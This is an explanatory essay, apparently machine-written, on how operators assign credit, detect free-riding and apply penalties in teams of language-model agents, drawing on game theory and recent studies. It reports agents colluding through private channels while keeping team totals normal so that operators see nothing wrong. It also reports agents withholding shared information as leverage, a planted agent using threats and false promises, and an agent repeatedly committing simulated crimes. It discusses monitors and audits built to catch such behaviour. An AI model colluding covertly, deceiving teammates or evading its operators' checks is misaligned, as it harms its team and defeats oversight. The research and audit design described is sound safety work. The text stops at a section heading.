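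Difference rewards can mislead when agents can substitute for each other. Suppose a team scores 60 points for a coder's program without a review and 90 with one. Its two reviewers find the same faults, so a second review adds nothing, and without a program the team scores 0. The coder's difference reward is 90. Each reviewer's is 0, because the other would have found the faults anyway. Both reviewers therefore look like free-riders, but dismissing both would lower the team's score by 30 points.

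The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, measures each agent's contribution to the joint result. It is the amount the agent adds when it joins the team, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Coder adds | Reviewer 1 adds | Reviewer 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
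| Coder, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Reviewer 1, coder, reviewer 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 2, coder, reviewer 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 1, reviewer 2, coder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 2, reviewer 1, coder | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 5 | 5 |

The averages add up to the team's 90 points. If reviewer 2 did nothing, its value would be 0 and reviewer 1's would rise to 15, so the Shapley value distinguishes an idle reviewer from a redundant one. But the formula gives equal credit to a copier and the agent it copied. When reviewer 2 duplicates reviewer 1's work, reviewer 1's credit falls from 15 to 5, and reviewer 2 also gets 5. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes the method for language-model agents, argues instead that copying another agent's work earns almost nothing.

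If a reviewer adds 30 points when it works alone and nothing when it has a colleague, no single number can fully describe its contribution. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that one fixed number per agent can account for every group's results only if the agents' work doesn't interact. The Shapley value, which gives each agent one number, averages the agent's contribution over smaller teams that the operator may never use.

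Neither measure shows how hard an agent worked. The coder gets 80 points because everything depends on the program, and it might have got them with little effort. A better way to look for slacking is to compare an agent with a replacement in the same role. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* defines the measure this way, with a default action in place of the agent's own, but warns that choosing the default can be difficult. In a team of language models, the default could be the work of a cheaper model. If swapping in that model doesn't change the result, the agent contributes no more than the cheaper model would.

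### What the reruns cost

Computing difference rewards takes one extra run per agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes how Tumer and Agogino did this with an air traffic simulator. The paper's own training replays a single step with one agent's firefighting removed. Shapley values require a result for every possible group of agents, which means seven groups for a team of three and 1,023 for a team of ten. An operator can save runs by randomly sampling the orders in which agents could join the team.

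A simulator can repeat everything else exactly, but language models often write something different each time. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that rerunning altered teams becomes expensive and unstable in large workflows. Suppose a team's score has a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run, and one agent adds 5 points. The operator needs about 32 runs with the agent and 32 without it for the difference to typically be two standard errors above zero. Measuring every member of a ten-agent team this way takes 352 runs, 32 with the full team and 32 with each member removed in turn.

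Removing an agent also changes what the others do. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system in which several agents each describe a region of a scan and another agent combines their findings into a report. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the change in the report's score also depended on how well the combining agent handled the missing input, a situation that would not arise in normal use.

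Some agents' contributions can't be measured by removing them. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies pairs in which one agent thinks about a problem and the other solves it. The solver can still answer without the thinker, but removing the solver leaves no answer to score.

### How training can produce a lazy agent

Agents may slack even when they gain nothing by it. In the pair from *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, the lazy agent was supposed to carry out the steps its partner planned. Both ran on the same model with different instructions, and training gave every turn the same reward, based on the final answer. Besides returning blanks, the lazy agent often just summarised what its partner had written.

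The researchers blame a detail of the training method, which divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. If two conversations reach the right answer from the same starting point, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of a half in the first and a quarter in the second. All else being equal, training reinforces the shorter conversation's turns twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so training favoured them.

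By the same arithmetic, training should also discourage short failures more strongly than long ones. The paper states the opposite, but its formula doesn't support that. The argument therefore explains why successful short attempts become more common, but not why short attempts in general would.

To measure laziness, the researchers hid one step of the conversation from the model and compared its predictions for the next step with and without it. If the predictions barely changed, the hidden step had little influence. During training, the lazy agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The pair's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%.

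To fix this, the researchers first stopped dividing by the number of turns. They also made influence part of the reward, averaging it over steps that expressed similar ideas in different conversations so that it depended less on wording. Finally, they let the agent that carries out the steps discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded restarts that made a right final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

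| Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, original training | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With the original training, the pair did worse than a single agent. Each part of the remedy seems to help. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3 with the full remedy, 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 when training still divided by the number of turns, and 45.3 without the reward for influence. Some of the other benchmarks are too small to show much. One has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's rise from 13.3% to 20% is two more correct answers.

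An operator with access to the models' probabilities could use the same measure to look for idle agents. But the measure can't expose sabotage, because it only detects influence, and an agent that misleads its partner also has plenty of influence.

### Rewarding agents that work in sequence

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward that is meant to make free-riding unprofitable from the start. In their system, MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game), agents answer a question one after another. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones, and the last agent's answer is the team's answer. An agent receives

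reward = (ρ/n)C − cost − P (only if C < B) + γ(c/B)C

where C is the score of the final answer, c the score of the agent's own output, B the pass mark and n the number of agents. The cost rises with the quality of the agent's output. The designer chooses ρ, P and γ.

The first two terms work as in a public goods game, and P is a group penalty like the withheld bonus. The last term is an individual bonus. If γ is 1, the pass mark is 0.5 and the final score is 0.8, an agent whose own output scores 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.96, and one whose output scores 0.3 gets 0.48.

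Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, P and γ are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every agent's choice is its best at each point in the sequence. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes something and the team passes.

This result depends partly on the proof's assumptions. One is that a language model never returns an empty answer, so every agent's contribution is positive whatever it chooses. But agents in the lazy-agent study sometimes returned blanks. The proof also requires each agent's share of an extra point in the final score, ρ/n, to exceed the cost of producing an extra point of quality. For the last agent, whose score is the team's score, this removes the dilemma because the reward for better work exceeds its cost.

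The design also needs an evaluator that scores each agent's own output. That is possible when all the agents attempt the same question, as they do here. But in a team with a planner, a coder and a tester, the operator doesn't have individual scores.

Liang and colleagues tested three small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When each agent saw only the previous output, the team scored 95% on school mathematics problems and 75% on MMLU, compared with 84% and 71% for majority voting. On the mathematics problems, the team narrowly beat the best single model, which scored 92% when given a few worked examples.

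In another comparison, with the models in a different order, the mechanism raised the score on the mathematics problems from 79% to 93%. Without it, the chain scored lower than its best member alone, so much of the gain only recovered what was lost by chaining the models. The comparison was between chains with and without the whole mechanism, so it doesn't show whether this reward works better than simply training the agents to answer correctly.

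Scores on the mathematics problems were between 61% and 72% when the weakest model answered last, and at least 90% in every other order. These scores measure the team's accuracy rather than each agent's contribution, so they don't show that the reward stopped anyone from free-riding.

### Comparing a coalition with the cooperative optimum

Several agents may also work together against the rest of the team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks where a program can calculate how well the team could have done. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds before they act. In one task, six software agents each choose a ticket to work on. Each knows its own skills and available time, and the team loses points if two agents choose the same ticket. The other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospitals.

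The team's overall regret is the gap between the best possible joint result and the actual one. To see who benefited, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate

agent's regret = most it could have earned, given the others' choices − what it earned

coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it.

For example, if two coalition members each fall 1 point short of their best option and the other four agents each fall 4 points short, the coalition advantage is 3 points. Calculating this requires a task whose total reward splits into a part for each agent. Because every agent acts only once, the program can calculate the alternatives without rerunning the models.

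The auditor also has to know which agents to test as a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues knew which ones to test because they had created the coalitions by giving two agents a private channel. An operator with no suspects would have to test all fifteen pairs in a team of six, and some pairs would come out ahead by chance.

In the main experiment, the two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude, and the researchers compared their behaviour with runs that had no such channel. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable effect on the agents' behaviour.

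It did affect what they wrote. A language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Some of this may be harmless. In one private message, an agent told its partner which task it would take and suggested that they avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague might. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

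GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, the private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose this model because it showed a large effect in the first experiment, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Agents that plan to collude may fail because they coordinate badly. Two agents running Kimi K2 passed up options that would have benefited them, even though they had been instructed to collude and could choose first. In other runs, colluding agents tried to steer their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours, and sometimes ended up worse off because they chose the same task. Presenting bad options as helpful advice worked more consistently.

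Colluding agents also need control over something that matters. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of department agents often lacked the means. When told to stay hidden, coalitions with the supply agent usually gained an advantage while the team's overall regret stayed near its normal level, so an operator who looked only at the joint result would have seen nothing wrong.

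Messages and actions therefore need separate checks. A judge that reads messages may flag agents whose plans have no effect, and a check on actions may flag agents that were just lucky. Across the 19 models, the two measures had a weak negative correlation that was not statistically significant.

Reading private messages can still prevent harm. In another experiment, the researchers told agents to collude and had a monitor post to the public channel every private agreement about who would take which task. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor did not distinguish harmful agreements from harmless ones, so it would also have exposed two honest agents dividing up their work. Exposure would do an honest pair little harm, but fining them on the same evidence would be unfair.

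### Auditing single steps at random

Holmstrom's theorem assumes that nobody can observe what an individual agent does. That assumption no longer holds if an operator logs each agent's inputs and outputs and inspects some of the steps. For example, the operator can rerun tests that an agent reported as passing, or compare an agent's summary with the source document. Like the spot checks of answers in the previous section, this works only if agents can't predict which steps the operator will inspect.

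The deterrence condition determines how many steps to check. Suppose the operator audits a share a of all steps. An audit detects slacking with probability d and wrongly flags honest work with probability e. Then p is ad and q is ae, and the condition becomes

a ≥ g / ((d − e)F)

where g is the gain from slacking on one step and F the fine.

In the two-agent example with equal sharing, an agent gains 2 by slacking. If audits catch 90% of slacking and wrongly flag 10% of honest work, the operator must audit a quarter of all steps for a fine of 10 to deter slacking. With a fine below 2.5, even auditing every step won't deter it.

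It matters whether the operator fines each flagged step or punishes an agent only once, for instance by removing it from the team. Suppose an agent's job has ten steps, it gains 2 from each step it slacks on, and the audits are as accurate as before. If the operator audits one random step, a fine of 25 is enough. Auditing two steps halves the fine needed to 12.5.

The operator could instead remove an agent after its first flagged step. With one audited step, the agent must then lose at least 25 from removal to be deterred from slacking throughout. The minimum loss is still 25 with two audits and rises to about 27 with three, because the rule then removes an honest agent 27% of the time. More audits help only if the operator bases removal on how many steps failed, rather than on a single flag.

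The operator can save effort by using the joint result to decide when to audit. In the two-agent example, a value of 10 instead of 20 means someone slacked. If the operator then audits one of the two agents at random, it catches the slacker 45% of the time, and a fine of about 4.4 is enough. While both agents work, it needs no audits. In a real team, honest mistakes would also trigger some audits. An operator that audited only after poor results would also miss a coalition like the one in the hospital task, which left the total almost unchanged, so it should audit some steps at random even when results look good.

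## Do language-model agents punish free-riders, and does it help?

Group members can also penalise each other directly, without waiting for an operator's audit. Economists have spent decades running experiments on how people do this, and researchers now run the same experiments with language-model agents.

### What punishment does among people

Fehr and Gächter ran the best-known experiments, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) and *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). Four people play a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round, and every token put in the pool returns 0.4 tokens to each player. In the punishment condition, players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the 2002 version, each token spent on punishment took three from its target. A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing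 them, and the other three players can cancel that gain by spending a total of four.

Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) puts the average human contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, people paid to punish even though the groups were reshuffled after every round and a punisher could not profit from the target's better behaviour later.

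People don't always punish free-riders, though. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities around the world, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, players often punished people who contributed more than they did themselves, which weakens the incentive to contribute. One explanation is revenge, since a free-rider who has lost tokens can guess that the high contributors punished them.

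### Letting agents choose a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted an experiment in which people chose each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. Each round, an agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep. It had another 20 to keep or, in the group with sanctions, to spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token or took away three. Without punishment, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

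| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
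| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns. The four models without special training in reasoning contributed a lot and kept doing so. Agents running o1-mini left the group with sanctions and drifted towards contributing nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between cooperating and free-riding, but each was run only once because it was expensive.

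People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. The models' preference makes some sense for the group, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total. But deterring free-riding takes more tokens with rewards than with punishments. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens costs an agent about 15, so contributors would need to receive about 15 more reward tokens than free-riders to earn as much. Five punishment tokens aimed at a free-rider have the same effect, and nobody has to spend them while everyone contributes.

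Punishment reduced the earnings of high-effort o3-mini agents by more than 10 tokens per round. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so without punishment each agent would have earned about 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or 47.5 tokens per round. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if all of them had free-ridden and nobody had punished.

The experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents chose their own group, and a model that tends to contribute may also tend to join the group with sanctions. Llama-3.3-70B gave about 94% of its tokens even when the researchers cut the effect of a punishment from three tokens to one, so the threat of punishment probably wasn't what kept its contributions high.

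### Why reasoning models gave less

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning pushes models towards strategies that benefit the individual but hurt the group. They had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave for their contributions. Agents in the cooperative pattern appealed to cooperation 92% of the time, compared with 28% for o1-mini. In more than a third of its decisions, o1-mini appealed to textbook game theory, under which a self-interested player contributes nothing.

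*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six games of cooperation and punishment. It found that the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to enforce norms.

But o3-mini doesn't fit this account well. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort went from low to high, although the share of free-riding rose too. At medium effort it never free-rode. The models in the table also differ in many ways besides whether they reason, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

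Yadav and colleagues' experiment, in which agents lost nothing by sharing information, gives further reason for doubt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, achieved 79% of what perfect play would, while o3 achieved 17% and the weaker o3-mini 50%. Across eight models, general capability and output were essentially unrelated.

Agents wrote private notes before acting, and 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it could have shared the information without losing it. These agents seem to have mistaken a shared task for a market. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of what perfect play achieves.

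The evidence that o3-mini withholds is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, but when software made all the requests, the group's output fell from 50% to 17% of perfect play. An agent determined to withhold would have done badly in both conditions. The large number of automatic requests may have caused part of the drop.

### When punishment lowers contributions

Teo compared games with and without a punishment stage, which tests more directly whether punishment helps. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an old open model. They played in groups of four for ten rounds, under the rules Herrmann and colleagues had used with people.

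| Players | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | – |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
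| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The last column shows whom the agents punished. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that contributed ten more tokens than another received about six more punishment points and lost roughly 18 tokens as a result. This is extreme antisocial punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors.

Bad targeting can't be the whole explanation, because contributions also fell with the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally. It is even harder to explain why contributions didn't rise with the largest model, whose fines were large enough on average to make contributing profitable. Each token an agent contributed reduced its punishment by about 0.25 points, worth 0.75 tokens, and cost it only 0.6 tokens.

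Teo checked whether agents punished out of revenge by comparing the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. The correlation was close to zero for every model, between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the models that punished high contributors already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

However, the agents may not have known that they had been punished. The prompts printed in the paper list past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not the punishments it received. The prompt that asks for a contribution doesn't mention a punishment stage either. If the agents saw nothing else, they could learn of a fine only by noticing that they had earned less than expected. People in the original experiments knew the rules in advance and saw what punishment had cost them. The missing information could explain both the lack of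 revenge and the failure of punishment to deter.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with a wider range of open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Adding punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by more than half of an agent's tokens. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment.

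The typical model spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on punishment. Each of those tokens destroyed three more, so agents lost an average of 10 tokens per round. Each agent earns only 12 tokens more when everyone contributes fully than when no one contributes, so this much punishment would have wiped out most of the gains from full cooperation.

Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change at all. They are weak evidence that punishment does the harm, because one already contributed everything and the other always gave exactly half. Without punishment, ten of the eleven models still gave about half of their tokens or more in the last round. Punishment works in human groups by stopping a decline in contributions, and most of these groups had no such decline.

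### Cases where punishment worked

Punishment has also raised contributions among agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a game in which a model predicted that punishment would raise contributions, used it, and then contributed more, and contributions stayed higher without further punishment. The paper presents this as an example of a fully successful simulation, so the example shows that this outcome is possible but not how common it is.

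*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned each agent a strategy. One strategy was to defect, and another was to cooperate and punish both defectors and agents that failed to punish. Agents told to punish picked the right targets very reliably. When the model chose the size of the penalties, defectors took over the population by the second iteration. When a penalty took 6 from the target and 1 from the punisher, the punishing cooperators took over.

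This suggests that Teo's agents punished the wrong members because nobody had told them what punishment was for, rather than because they couldn't tell a free-rider from a contributor. An operator that wants agents to enforce a rule should probably state the rule and set the penalty, instead of just giving them the option to punish.

### One free-rider among cooperators

Most of these experiments use groups of copies of one model, which tend to behave alike, so there may be no obvious free-rider to punish. Other researchers add one deliberately. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review of early work, describes a network of agents running Claude 2.1 in which the direct neighbours of malicious agents cut their contributions sharply and agents one step further away cut theirs less. The review also reports that agents gave more after a free-rider joined, to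 make up for the loss, which keeps the project going but also rewards the free-rider.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) put one uncooperative agent into groups of four that shared a resource, such as a stock of fish. Another model wrote several plans for this agent, picked the best using criteria that included persuasiveness and difficulty of detection, and revised it after every turn. Some plans relied on open greed, and others on threats or false promises.

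With GPT-4.1-mini, four cooperative agents always made the stock last all 12 rounds and collected an average of 120 units each. With one uncooperative agent, the stock lasted about five rounds and the average fell to 48. But free-riders don't cause every collapse. Groups running Mistral-7B exhausted the stock after one round even when all four agents were supposed to cooperate. Only the two OpenAI models in the test cooperated perfectly.

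The other three agents could object during the discussion, but the game gave them no way to fine or exclude anyone. The results therefore show how much damage one agent can do when the group can't sanction it, but not whether the group would have used a sanction if it had one.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues class punishment as one of the uncooperative strategies. In a sample plan, an agent warns that it will take 40 units every turn if anyone takes more than 8. When another agent takes 15, the first agent carries out the threat for the rest of the game. Groups with this type of punisher lasted relatively long, since it did nothing until someone broke the limit. But once it acts, the penalty harms everyone who depends on the stock, including the agents that kept to the limit.

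In a later version of the paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested whether language models could spot the uncooperative agent. The models detected some kinds of behaviour, but others remained largely undetectable.

### Wording, training, textbooks and memory

Researchers have offered several explanations for why agents punish so differently from people. The wording of the prompt matters, but Teo found no word that was consistently best or worst. Teo described a sanction as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" without changing its cost or effect, and concludes that the harm comes from the sanction's cost rather than its name.

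The figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. Agents running the 14-billion-parameter model gave 10.7 tokens in the final round when the prompt referred to punishment and 5.9 when it referred to points. That gap is twice the largest effect of adding punishment in the main comparison, which used the word "deduction". With the 7-billion-parameter model, the word "fee" turned the loss into a small gain. Testing only one wording could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about punishment.

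Bin Tareaf tested many other changes to the prompts, though not to the description of the sanction. Changing the content, such as by telling an agent that it was self-interested, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changing the layout but not the information shifted behaviour in 8 of 71, but some of those effects were very large. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two possible actions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw free-riding by o1-mini drop from 69% to 46% in a single run after they rewrote the game as a story about a community project.

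Training models to follow instructions accounts for some of the high contributions. Teo compared versions of each model before and after this training, and the trained versions contributed more in the first round. Of the settings he varied, training had the strongest influence on first-round contributions. A model that has learned to be helpful may contribute by habit. That would also explain why fines have so little effect on it, since it never calculated whether contributing would earn it more.

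Agents might also be reproducing behavior from experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf tested for this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, so the responder can punish a low offer by giving up their own share. He changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse any offer below 40.

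Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason, set its threshold for accepting offers where the new rule required. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. That is roughly the threshold people use in the ordinary game, so the model may well have been reproducing a memorized result. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

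Recitation doesn't explain the public goods results well, though. An agent repeating what it had read about Fehr and Gächter would contribute less over time without punishment and more with it, but most of the models did neither. o1-mini's behavior is much closer to the textbook argument that a selfish player should contribute nothing, which it often cited.

Teo's explanation is that a model settles on a style of play when it recognises the type of game, and keeps to it. When he told agents running the largest model what the others would give, they gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, about as much as people do. But over ten real rounds, contributions stayed flat or rose slightly. People tend to give less in the last round, but agents running the largest model almost always gave their usual amount, even after he told them the round was the last.

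Limited memory could produce the same pattern. An agent in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game saw the last five rounds, but the other players' labels changed every round, so it couldn't recognise a repeat offender. Teo's agents apparently had no record of fines. The response to a stated contribution suggests that agents can adjust when given the relevant fact. Before concluding that fines don't influence language models, it would be worth repeating Teo's experiment and telling each agent in the prompt what it lost and why.

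### What token games show about working agents

The people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments took their earnings home, but an agent can't spend its tokens after the game and tries to earn them only as far as its prompt or training leads it to. Losing access to a machine it needs for a task might affect its behavior more than losing tokens.

Agents that cooperate in one game won't necessarily cooperate elsewhere either. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* reports that adding agents programmed to be generous raised cooperation in a public goods game, but that most of the other agents went back to pursuing their own interest in new environments. Bin Tareaf considers all his findings exploratory except the finding that agents form shared naming conventions, and he considers none solid enough to apply to people.

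These experiments also don't show how today's leading models would use the power to punish. Teo and Bin Tareaf used small open models, and the reasoning models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment date from early 2025 or before. Results varied so much between models that extrapolating from old ones would be guesswork.

The games are still an easy way to find faults. In them, agents that could punish sometimes fined the best contributors, or spent more on fines than cooperation was worth. An operator can check for both faults before letting working agents fine each other. It could plant a free-rider in a copy of the real task, try several wordings of the penalty, and record how often the agents fine the free-rider and how often they fine someone else. It should also run the same group without penalties, since several of the groups in these experiments did better that way.

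## What makes a penalty deter an AI agent?

A penalty deters an AI agent if it causes that agent, or another in its position, to act differently. This can happen if the agent reads about the penalty, if training builds the penalty into the agent's reward, or if the operator bears the penalty and fixes the agent. A group can also protect itself without changing how the agent behaves. For example, if a team cuts off a coding agent that keeps breaking the build, the damage stops even if the agent never learns why.

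### Protection without deterrence

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that many AI agents write and review together. Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent punished in one round may not remember it in the next. Johnson concludes that penalties have to work as access controls. For example, a cap on an agent's submissions limits the harm it can do even if the agent doesn't change its behavior.

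In this protocol, agents vote on each contribution, and the votes stay hidden until voting closes. An agent's vote counts for more if it has a good reputation, which depends partly on the score

reputation = a / (a + b)

where a and b both start at 1. The system raises a when the group accepts the agent's contribution or the agent's vote matches the final decision, and raises b when the opposite happens. An agent with nine good outcomes and one bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83.

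Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents. Some were honest, while others approved everything, malfunctioned, copied the most reputable voter or manipulated votes. The table shows the share of accepted contributions that were good.

| Rule | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Protocol without hidden votes | 74.4% | 72.1% |
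| Protocol without reputation | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Protocol without sanctions | 82.6% | 80.7% |

The agents in Johnson's simulation followed scripts, so no penalty could have deterred them. The whole gain over majority voting came from protection rather than deterrence, mostly from hiding votes and giving unreliable voters less weight. Switching off the sanctions changed nothing. Johnson says this is because no agent ever broke enough rules to trigger one, but the same results list sanctions against 3 to 7% of the honest and malfunctioning agents. Whichever is right, the simulation provides no evidence that the sanctions work.

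The protocol also had no overall advantage on real data. Johnson replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, a system in which users of the social network X rate notes attached to posts. The protocol matched the official outcome 98.9% of the time, while majority voting matched it 99.1% of the time. The protocol did better on notes with few ratings and worse on those with more than 200.

A system can also refuse harmful actions before they take effect. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built a simulated town where ten agents running a Grok model could punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. In 18 runs, software the researchers had designed checked every action and blocked all 341 attempts at these four.

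A rule that has the software refuse harmful actions must name every such action. In one run that allowed a limited number of crimes of each kind, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Refusal also doesn't help against free-riding, because when an agent does too little, there is no action to refuse.

Removing a free-rider may not help much. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues study groups that can survive only if every member takes part. When exclusion is the only penalty, it has little effect on a free-rider because the free-rider has already stopped taking part.

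### Penalties that an agent reads about

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a penalty can change its behavior during a task only through the text it reads, such as its instructions, its notes or a message. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared towns of AI agents with and without enforcement in one experiment. With enforcement, the prompt told the agents that anyone who saw or suffered a crime could report it at the police station, and that the offender would be penalized if the report was proven. Reports succeeded only some of the time in some of these towns, while in others a signed record of every action proved any report of a real crime.

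One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes. Its profile contained instructions to create conflict, including physical confrontations. The table gives totals over five runs of each kind.

| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Reports may be proven | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Reports of real crimes are always proven | 251 | 9 | 11 |

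The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the prompt announced penalties. Since so few reports led to a penalty, the announcement probably mattered more than actually being punished. Five runs are too few to be sure, because results varied widely between them.

Anchor committed more crimes with enforcement than without it. In a follow-up experiment, agents could file reports from anywhere, which led to many more penalties. Anchor received 54 of the 57. After 49 of the 57 penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, typically on its next turn. Seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated reports as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

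However, the penalties were also too small. An agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of influence, a score that sets its pay, but lost 210 if a report of the crime was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the average loss per crime would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. A purely self-interested agent would therefore have kept offending too. With this penalty, agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable.

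An operator that wants a penalty to work in this way should state it in the prompt and tell the agent when it has been penalized. The operator should also check whether the agent's instructions reward the conduct the penalty punishes. If they do, as with Anchor, rewriting the instructions is probably easier than imposing a larger fine.

### How a penalty enters training

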